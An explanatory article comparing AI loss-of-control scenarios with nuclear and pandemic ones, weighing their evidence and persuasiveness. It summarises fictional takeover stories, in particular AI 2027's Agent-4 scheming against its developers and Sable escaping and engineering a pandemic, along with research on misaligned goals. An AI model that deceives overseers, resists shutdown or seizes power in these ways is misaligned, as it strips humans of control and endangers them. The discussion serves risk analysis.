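# How persuasive are concrete AI catastrophe scenarios compared with nuclear and pandemic scenarios?

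## What is being compared, and what counts as a persuasive scenario?

Nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are three ways in which human activity might end in disaster for the whole species. The best-known text to group them is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence that the San Francisco non-profit released on 30 May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, agreeing that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", like dealing with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to whole societies. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta. Some signatories came from the nuclear and pandemic fields, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for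 Disarmament Affairs.

The signatories did not say how extinction would come about. The organisers explained in a preamble that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted a short text to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts were worried. Readers disagreed about what the threat was. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, took risk "from AI" to imply an autonomous rogue agent. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a lecturer in robotics at the University of Surrey, thought the warning was mostly about people misusing AI (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*).

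Other critics objected to the sentence listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The United States used nuclear weapons in war in 1945, and pandemics have killed millions of people, whereas an AI takeover has never happened. Matt Duckham, a professor at RMIT University in Australia, called the comparison "simply absurd" in RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*. Lazar and colleagues pointed out that the world was still in the middle of a pandemic and that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They argued that signatories who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down the data centres at once, while those who believed the danger depended on some unforeseeable scientific advance, as the three suspected most did, should work on more urgent harms first.

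The second half of that dilemma depends on how far off the danger is, and the evidence on that has changed since 2023. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing and as an early warning. The dilemma also leaves out preparation time, since a danger that is years away can still need work now if the work takes years.

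Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had made roughly that argument in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He wanted the conversations "that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb", and remarked that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. Both parallels compare AI's current stage to the period before the event. So he and his critics agree that there is no precedent, but disagree about how much fear is reasonable without one.

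### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans. A global catastrophe is a disaster short of extinction, with no agreed minimum size. The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) mentions one threshold of 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and another of a tenth of the world's population, which is now about 80 times as high. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

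Forecasters need wording that someone can later check. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and generalists estimated the probability of catastrophe and extinction. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

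An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) lists several ways to suffer one with people still alive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an advanced civilisation that is flawed beyond repair. To explain why the category matters, he borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing the last 1% also prevents all future lives. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, for the billion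 years that Earth may stay habitable, comes to at least $10^{16}$ lives of normal length. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, critics reply that counting hypothetical lives draws attention away from catastrophes that real people are living through.

The choice of definition changes the ranking, whether or not one agrees with Parfit. Xia and colleagues, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, estimate that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill over five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke darkened the sky (other modellers expect less soot and milder effects). That would be the worst disaster in human history, but about three billion people would survive, so it would be a global catastrophe and not extinction. Whether it would be existential depends on whether the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom thinks one might expect them to, so a scenario of permanent collapse needs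 a reason why they don't.

If AI systems came to run the world's important institutions and nobody could take the power back, that could well be an existential catastrophe even if hardly anyone died, but a death count would not capture it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for permanent loss of control without extinction, with outcomes ranging from a dystopia to the "complete marginalization of humanity", locked in indefinitely. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes such outcomes. The tournament's definitions exclude them, so percentages from the two are not directly comparable.

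### Loss of control, misalignment and superintelligence

People use "loss of control" for very different things. In the narrow sense, AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nearly this definition, but also includes cases in which regaining control is merely "extremely costly". The report distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from a passive one, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

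Some definitions of loss of control are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which doesn't require the loss to be permanent. The definition in a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and, read literally, could cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction.

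Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, worry that such looseness invites people to raise false alarms and then to dismiss the whole subject. They rated 12 scenarios from the literature by how much harm each does and how hard it is to stop. The mildest category, "deviation", is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control means extinction. This is a sensible way to distinguish a runaway software agent from human extinction, but it leaves out a bloodless takeover, because Stix and colleagues considered human disempowerment too uncertain to place.

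Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. It makes loss of control more likely but not certain, since operators can switch off a misaligned system that is too weak to stop them. Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction could also cause loss of control, even if the alignment problem had been solved. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers include it in their definition of loss of control, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The scenario that ÓhÉigeartaigh identifies as most directly linked to extinction combines misalignment, superintelligence and loss of control. A system with superhuman planning ability and slightly wrong goals treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets past it, and changes the world in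 ways that people do not survive, even if it is indifferent to them rather than hostile.

### Scenarios, arguments, forecasts and exercises

That last story is barely a concrete scenario, meaning a dated or ordered story of particular events leading to a catastrophe. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, asked for such a scenario in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, writing that "Extinction is a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations." He went through the dangers that the Center for AI Safety listed on its website and, apart from weapons, could not see how any of them would kill eight billion people. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month narrative from 2025, is the best-known attempt to supply a concrete scenario.

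Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College in London, defended the worry in the Science Media Centre's round-up with a general argument rather than a specific scenario. He knew of no compelling reason why a computer could not do whatever a brain can do. He then asked whether a large number of superintelligent aliens with internet access might devise a way to eliminate humans. If nobody can prove that they couldn't, Thomas thought it prudent to treat the possibility as a threat. Because this argument has no dates or order of events, showing that a particular story is wrong does not refute it. But very few things can be proved impossible, and a rule that treats everything else as a threat does not help anyone choose between threats.

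A forecast assigns a probability to a defined outcome by a given date. It need not describe how that outcome would happen, so two people can give the same probability while imagining quite different scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the headline results of the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe. The median specialist put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record on short-range questions) put it at 1%.

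Planning exercises start by assuming that the disaster happens. Officials who rehearse for a pandemic assume an outbreak and work out who does what on the second day. Stix and colleagues take a similar approach to loss of control. They advise on what access and permissions an AI system should have, and they explicitly decline to estimate how likely any specific scenario is. It is therefore a mistake to quote a planning scenario as a prediction or to criticize it as improbable.

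### Convincing people and deserving to

Persuasiveness is how far a scenario changes people's beliefs or priorities, whether or not it should. Researchers can measure it by asking people the same questions twice. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard before and after it, and one question used the 2023 sentence word for word. Such a study can show that opinions changed, but not that they became more accurate.

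People's estimates of tiny probabilities can change greatly even when they have learned nothing new. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave the same risk as a percentage.

Evidential support is separate from how gripping a story is, and a story can have plenty of one and very little of the other. A scenario's support depends largely on its mechanistic plausibility, meaning how well precedent, measurement or accepted theory supports each causal step. For example, some physicists once considered whether a particle collider might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself, until nothing is left of the planet. The scenario is gripping, but according to the astronomer Martin Rees, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites,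 the theories that physicists favour put the risk from present-day experiments at zero. Cosmic rays have also long been colliding at much higher energies without causing such a disaster.

Influenza is the opposite case. Nearly everyone has heard of it, but hardly anyone finds it exciting. Its mechanism is well understood, and it has a precedent in the 1918 pandemic, which killed at least 17 million people. If Hendrycks is right about the years before COVID-19, the public still gave pandemics little thought after a century of that evidence.

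The 1918 pandemic, however, makes another pandemic with tens of millions of deaths entirely believable but does much less to make extinction believable. ÓhÉigeartaigh, having reviewed the literature, knows of no credible work that sets out a plausible path from a natural pandemic to human extinction. Extinction would be unprecedented for all three threats, and the advantage that nuclear war and pandemics have over AI is that smaller versions of them have already happened.

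Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told the Science Media Centre that superintelligence is a familiar plot from Hollywood, "and that familiarity makes it compelling, but it is nonetheless false." It is plausible that familiarity makes the scenario more persuasive, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is false, because a film can resemble something that later happens. Bostrom similarly argues that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. Neither remark settles how likely an AI takeover is, which can only be judged by examining the steps that would lead to one.

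Comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics therefore requires three separate comparisons. The first is of the causal steps, and how much of the path from the first event to the last has support from precedent, measurement or accepted theory. The second is of the probabilities and priorities that specialists and forecasters assign to each threat. The third is of public concern, which may follow the other two or may follow news coverage and films. Only the causal steps bear directly on whether a scenario ought to convince anyone. Expert opinion is indirect evidence, and it is stronger where the experts' past judgements could be tested against events.

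## How are loss-of-control scenarios built?

Most published loss-of-control stories go through the same six steps, in roughly this order:

1. The story starts from technology that already exists, usually language models that can write code and operate a computer. This assumes that the systems that later become dangerous will descend from today's, so that what researchers know about today's still applies.
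2. AI becomes more capable until it outperforms people at most of the work that matters. This assumes that no shortage of chips, data or ideas holds it up for long. The faster stories also assume that AI does much of the research.
3. The systems' goals diverge from what the developers intended. This assumes that training can produce the right behaviour without producing the right goals, and that developers can't check which goals they got.
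4. People fail to notice, or notice and fail to act. This assumes either that the tests are misleading or that competition makes stopping look more dangerous than carrying on.
5. AI systems gain power over computers, then institutions, then physical industry. This assumes that people hand the power over or cannot prevent the systems from taking it.
6. The outcome becomes irreversible. This assumes that no group of people can take the power back, and that the AI systems no longer need human help, since otherwise people would still have something to bargain with.

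The most detailed example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said they wrote it because many people said some sort of AI takeover could happen, but hardly anyone had worked through what it would look like. He said a concrete story would let critics point to where they thought it went wrong.

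### How research speeds up in AI 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on building AI that can speed up AI research. The story describes this speedup with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power.

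| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates routine coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Copies of Agent-3 do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI matches the best humans at all AI research tasks | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

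The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. The scenario attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate. A multiplier of $m$ therefore makes overall progress about $(m+1)/2$ times as fast as normal, so the tenfold multiplier of June 2027 makes it about 5.5 times as fast.

These numbers are lower than the size of the AI workforce might suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Research on algorithms still goes only four times as fast, because experiments need computing time and extra coders help less and less. "AI 2027" also predicts that research would run out of discoveries even at a huge multiplier. If the cost of training a given model normally halves every year, at a multiplier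 of 100 it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before reaching physical limits.

To date the later milestones, the authors estimated how long people alone would need to get from each one to the next, then shortened the estimate to allow for AI assistance. For example, if people would need five years and AI made the work 15 times faster on average, the step would take four months. These estimates take the scenario from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. The authors described the pace of 2027 as roughly their median guess, but thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, a year of the story would take five years, giving governments far more time to react.

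### The vote and the two endings

In "AI 2027", OpenBrain's models gradually become misaligned. Agent-2 is mostly aligned but tends to flatter. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to its overseers, which is not always what is good. Agent-4's goals conflict with the company's, and it acts on them. "AI 2027" attributes this to the training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a few areas where answers can be checked, it cannot distinguish honest answers from those that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with drives to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and with practically no concern for what humans want.

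In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence in September 2027 that the company's model Agent-4 is working against it, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. China stole an earlier model in February, and its leading AI company is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has a separate ending for each decision, and the vote is 6–4 in both.

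In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 is so useful that officials come to rely on it for advice and then for most decisions. During 2028 the United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, set up special zones where AI directs the building of factories and robots. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, but both old systems were misaligned, and the new one inherits their goals. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

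In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in dozens of outside researchers and soon has enough evidence to shut it down. OpenBrain then trains a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. To protect the US lead, the president transfers most of the computing power of rival American companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. The American AI ends up aligned, but a small group of officials and executives holds enormous power, and Lifland told AXRP that this ending might not be great either.

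He also said that humanity barely makes it through in it. The authors had tried to write a version that would still work if alignment took much longer than a few months to solve, but they couldn't make the necessary international politics realistic. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with unlimited time they would have portrayed a range of futures, but they settled for two because their resources were limited. The single vote is therefore partly a product of the format, and isn't good evidence that one committee meeting would really decide the matter.

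In the race ending, people lose their last plausible chance of control around December 2027, two and a half years before most of them die. The existential catastrophe therefore comes well before the extinction and would still have happened without it. Lifland and his co-authors are also much less sure about the killing. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and said that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. His reason was that keeping people alive would take few of such an AI's resources, so it might spare them if it cared about them even slightly.

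### From trend estimates to a story

According to Lifland, the story in *AI 2027* was only partly based on forecasts made beforehand, though it came with several research supplements. Dean's forecast of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the text. For the AIs' goals, the authors listed hypotheses and chose the one they thought most likely, although Lifland recalled giving it a probability of only about 10% or 20%. The forecasts of when superhuman coders would arrive, and how fast progress would go afterwards, came later. They affected the spacing of the milestones, but mostly they explained reasoning that was already in the story.

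AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and written again. Its authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. They also tried to include a realistic number of surprising events, since choosing the most likely event every month would have made the story too uneventful. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

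A long story is hard to change once it is written. When Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead of its rivals, so the story has one company in the lead. The rivals had caught up considerably by publication, but the authors kept the single leader because changing it would have affected everything later in the story. Moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have been similarly laborious.

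The supplements therefore show that the story is consistent with estimates the AI Futures Project found reasonable, but they are not independent evidence for it. The later parts of the story also have less support. For 2025 and 2026, the group relied heavily on extending existing trends. From 2027 the trends start to reinforce themselves, and by October the group is guessing at the strategy of systems smarter than its members, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

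### How the predictions have fared

In February 2026, the two main forecasters graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. To get the 65% figure, they averaged over categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average over the 15 gives 75%.

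The individual results were mixed. The authors had expected the best model to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. AI was speeding up research less than the story predicted, mainly because the authors now thought they had overestimated the effect at the outset. The leading American company was also at most two months ahead of its American rivals, compared with three to nine months in the story.

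Later in 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead raised the estimated pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They thought the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. They thought the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, since they had seen no sign of the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects. Their largest error was about public opinion. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no rise in concern about AI, though they suspected it was a poor measure.

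This is a respectable record for a story with so many checkable details, even allowing for the authors having graded their own predictions. But it covers the parts of the story based on trends. Events in 2025 could not confirm or refute the claims about Agent-4's goals, how the committee would vote, or whether anyone could later regain control.

The authors have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and the others' were later. By early 2026, his median had slipped to 2030 and Lifland's was about 2035. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. This milestone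 is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later update moved the dates slightly earlier still.

That update also contains a simple model in which $u$ is the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, and $u-1$, the gain over unaided work, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current $u$ of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a $u$ of 20 for the automated coder. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$ doublings, or about 21 months.

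The result depends heavily on the starting value, which nobody knows well. A survey of Anthropic's staff suggested a speed-up factor of about 4, while an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found 1.04 to 1.2 and probably understated the effect. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation takes nearly nine doublings, or about 44 months. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from coding speed-up, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete gave him almost the same date. However, he chose the inputs to all three himself, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

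All these dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government or company slowing development would not prove them wrong.

### The steps that drew most criticism

The title put a year in everyone's mind, and much of the criticism was about timing. The original forecast relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The horizon had been doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. Much depended on whether the doublings would keep getting faster. In one version of the forecast, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

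$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at fifteen minutes or at one second. The curve needs strong support because it will produce an early date from almost any data. The authors also considered other possibilities, but Lifland agreed on AXRP that changing how fast the doublings accelerate can affect the forecast a lot.

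The best-known critique came from the blogger titotal. Lifland said that it made some good points, which led him to adjust the model, and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. But Lifland rejected the suggestion that such forecasts have little value, and thought titotal too dismissive of the exercise. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* took a position between the two. It welcomed the challenge, but found that titotal in several places demanded too close a match between the model and past data. The AI 2027 forecasters now give most weight to coding speed-up, partly because nobody can say what time horizon an automated coder would need. This change supports the critics' narrower point that the model had problems.

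The scenario's assumptions about the AIs' goals matter more than its timing, and they have much less evidence behind them. If superhuman coders arrive in 2032, everything after them could still happen in the same order. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked how the team had decided that alignment would fail, Lifland answered that it was probably just the team's median view going in. He said he was confused about how likely alignment was to go well, and he knew of no measurable trend that could support a forecast about alignment the way task length supports the capability forecast.

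Filan also pressed him on how Agent-4 succeeds in making its successor loyal. If alignment is too hard for people, one might expect it to be hard for an AI too. Lifland accepted that the two difficulties are related. His main answer was that far more effort goes into the problem in the story, perhaps a thousand times what human researchers could manage. It might also be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people to instil different ones. The first answer works only if more research effort can solve the problem. If it can, then people with enough time or trustworthy AI assistants might solve it too, which is roughly what happens in the slowdown ending.

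Lifland said the authors had not thought much about the exact timing of the two-year wait between superintelligence and the killing. The general idea was that an AI already in control would lose little by waiting until it no longer needed people.

### Sudden and gradual takeovers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a more abrupt story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company called Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems overnight, using an enormous number of chips. Sable becomes much more capable than its makers realise and has aims of its own. It escapes from the company, quietly builds up money and influence, and causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI. Eventually it no longer needs them, and everybody dies. The story has no branch point and no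 good ending. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the sequence of events as only an illustration, but they are confident about the outcome.

Agent-4, by contrast, never escapes. The AI Futures Project considered an escape possible but not the most likely course, because an AI that stays keeps access to the company's computing power and soon gains the government's trust. The two stories therefore depend on different human failures. Sable succeeds because nobody notices in time, whereas the safety team in *AI 2027* notices and writes a memo but is outvoted.

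Several reviewers of the book objected to the sudden jump. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought that the argument still depended on a very rapid leap in capability and that the book did too little to justify expecting one. The philosopher William MacAskill made the related objection that if progress is more gradual, people can learn from weaker systems and use them to help align stronger ones. The book answers that, however slow the progress, there must be a first time that an AI is able to kill everyone, and safety methods tested before that point have to work after it. That is true, but slow progress would make the last harmless system more like the first dangerous one, so the earlier tests would be more informative.

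Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had described two slower failures in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, AI becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, but less good at pursuing what they actually care about. The measures keep improving while people gradually lose control. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. A shock, such as a war or natural disaster, then sets off a chain of failures among automated systems that people can no longer do without.

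*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a loss of control without a scheming AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and institutions can gradually stop serving human interests even if every AI does as its operator asks. People may see this happening, but any company or country that refuses to replace people with AI falls behind the others.

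The gradual stories need no leap in capability, and the last one needs no AI with hostile goals. Their final step is harder to make plausible. If people lose influence over decades and in plain view, voters and governments have many chances to reverse the loss, and the writer has to explain why they take none of them. Writers usually point to competition, which is a reasonable explanation, though countries sometimes agree to limit things that each of them would like to have.

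*AI 2027* is more like these stories than it is reputed to be. AI capability rises suddenly, but power shifts over two years through contracts, appointments and official approvals. Most people in the story are pleased with how things are going until mid-2030.

### Sets of scenarios, and the new stories of 2026

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, instead wrote five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* is meant to help policymakers with decisions they face today. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how far a few developers dominate the most advanced work. CFG describes their positions on these two scales as approximate, and it also considered other factors when building the scenarios. In "The Plateau", models run short of useful training data, still make basic reasoning mistakes in 2026, and end up with useful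 but narrow applications.

That scenario was already a poor description of 2026 by the middle of the year, when the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at 70–90% of the pace in its own much faster story. A set of scenarios can still be useful when one of them is wrong, because that one wasn't presented as the forecast. Policymakers can also check whether a measure would be useful in all five worlds, which a single story doesn't allow. The disadvantage is that neither of the two variables covers how hard AI is to align, which may be the most important unknown for loss of control. CFG contrasts such sets with *What 2026 looks like*, a single detailed story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He has since pointed out that it anticipated $100 million training runs and restrictions on chip exports.

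The scenarios of 2026 address particular gaps in *AI 2027*. In January the AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which drops the single leading company and has several powerful AIs with different goals. Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, now thinks a close race is more likely than the race it depicts, but he is unsure whether it would be safer. With more developers, power is less concentrated, and an aligned AI at one company might help detect a misaligned one at another, but each company also has more reason to hurry.

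The group's other big scenario of the year, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal rather than a prediction, as Kokotajlo stressed in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* summarises it as a case for an international deal to put off superintelligence until that year. Before it came out, Lifland told AXRP that governments in the new scenario would act as its writers hope, while technical progress on alignment would follow what they expect. The 2025 slowdown ending did roughly the reverse, combining realistic politics with a lucky break on alignment. Lifland said that without a deal, human-level AI in the new story would probably arrive in about 2030, so the date in the title does not mean the group has pushed its forecast back thirteen years.

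## How do the steps to an AI catastrophe compare with those to a nuclear or pandemic one?

In scenarios of nuclear war and natural pandemics, the early steps are well supported and the last one is not. Warheads and influenza exist and can kill millions of people, but there is no good account of how either would kill everyone. Critics of AI scenarios say that poorly supported steps appear much earlier in them, and that they rely on an adversary that adapts to whatever people do against it. This criticism was fairer in 2023 than it is now, because there is more evidence for some of the early steps. The critics also leave out engineered pandemics, whose early steps are weakly supported too.

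| Link | Nuclear war | Pandemic | AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the hazard exist today? | Yes, about 12,200 warheads | Natural pathogens do; no known engineered one could threaten civilisation | Capable AI does; no known system could overpower humanity |
| Has it caused mass death? | Yes, in 1945 | Yes, many times | No |
| What sets it off? | A government's decision, perhaps a mistaken one | Nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release | AI with the wrong goals, and people who fail to notice or stop it |
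| How does it spread? | Fire and fallout, then smoke, cold and hunger | Infection | Through computers, and through people handing over decisions |
| Can anyone model its scale? | Direct deaths fairly well; famine only with wide disagreement | Natural outbreaks from past ones; engineered ones poorly | Not so far |
| What would turn catastrophe into extinction? | Far larger arsenals, or weapons built for the purpose | Infection of nearly everyone with almost no survivors, or further disasters | AI that no longer needs people and has a reason to remove them, or no reason to spare them |

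### What exists, and what it has done

Nuclear weapons are the easiest of these hazards to count. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Counting is also getting harder because New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their strategic deployments, expired in February 2026 without a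 replacement.

Of the three risks, pandemics have by far the longest record of killing people. Estimates of the death toll from the 1918 influenza range from 17.4 million to 100 million, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists brought new diseases in the 15th and 16th centuries. That is far closer to extinction than the 1918 influenza came, but the deaths were caused by several unfamiliar diseases, and the rest of the world survived.

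AI has no comparable record. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND called pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". That is hard to dispute as a description of the past.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compared the three in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND review of the evidence on six hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security. They point out that AI, unlike the other five, has no physical effect of its own. A warhead or a virus can kill directly, while an AI system has to act through machines, people or some other weapon. An AI scenario therefore needs extra steps to reach mass death, and each step needs support.

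### What sets the disaster off

A nuclear war starts when a government decides to use its weapons, possibly because it has misread a warning. The weapons are ready, and Willis and colleagues remark that governments openly threaten to cause this catastrophe as a matter of policy. It is therefore entirely believable that a government would start a nuclear war, but nobody knows how often to expect it. The only nuclear attacks so far, in August 1945, are no basis for calculating a rate, and published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

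Natural pandemics start without anyone intending them. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that they will become more common, but little evidence for assessing the risk from laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens. A deliberate global attack requires someone who wants to cause one. Such people are rare, though they have existed. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that hoped to kill everyone except its own few thousand members. It carried out local attacks with a nerve agent but fell far short of that goal.

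For AI, the trigger combines several steps from the published scenarios: systems become much more capable, their goals diverge from what developers intended, and people fail to notice or to act. The growth in capability has the most support, because anyone can check it every few months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the leading systems could write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help plan tasks with many steps, though they were much better at some of these tasks than others. Models released since then are stronger. The early predictions in *AI 2027* have also been fairly accurate, which further supports this step.

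Experiments now provide evidence about goals too. Willis and colleagues cite research in which a system learned a goal that fitted its training but was wrong when conditions changed. Other research they cite suggests that retraining a faulty system can hide the fault instead of removing it. The early warnings in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Singapore Consensus are consistent with this research.

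There is now evidence that training can go wrong in this way and that tests can miss it. But only argument supports the further claim that a system would keep one harmful aim for months or years, through retraining and replacement, and pursue it competently on a large scale. Misbehavior in a test shows that a model can misbehave, but not whether it has long-term aims or what they might be.

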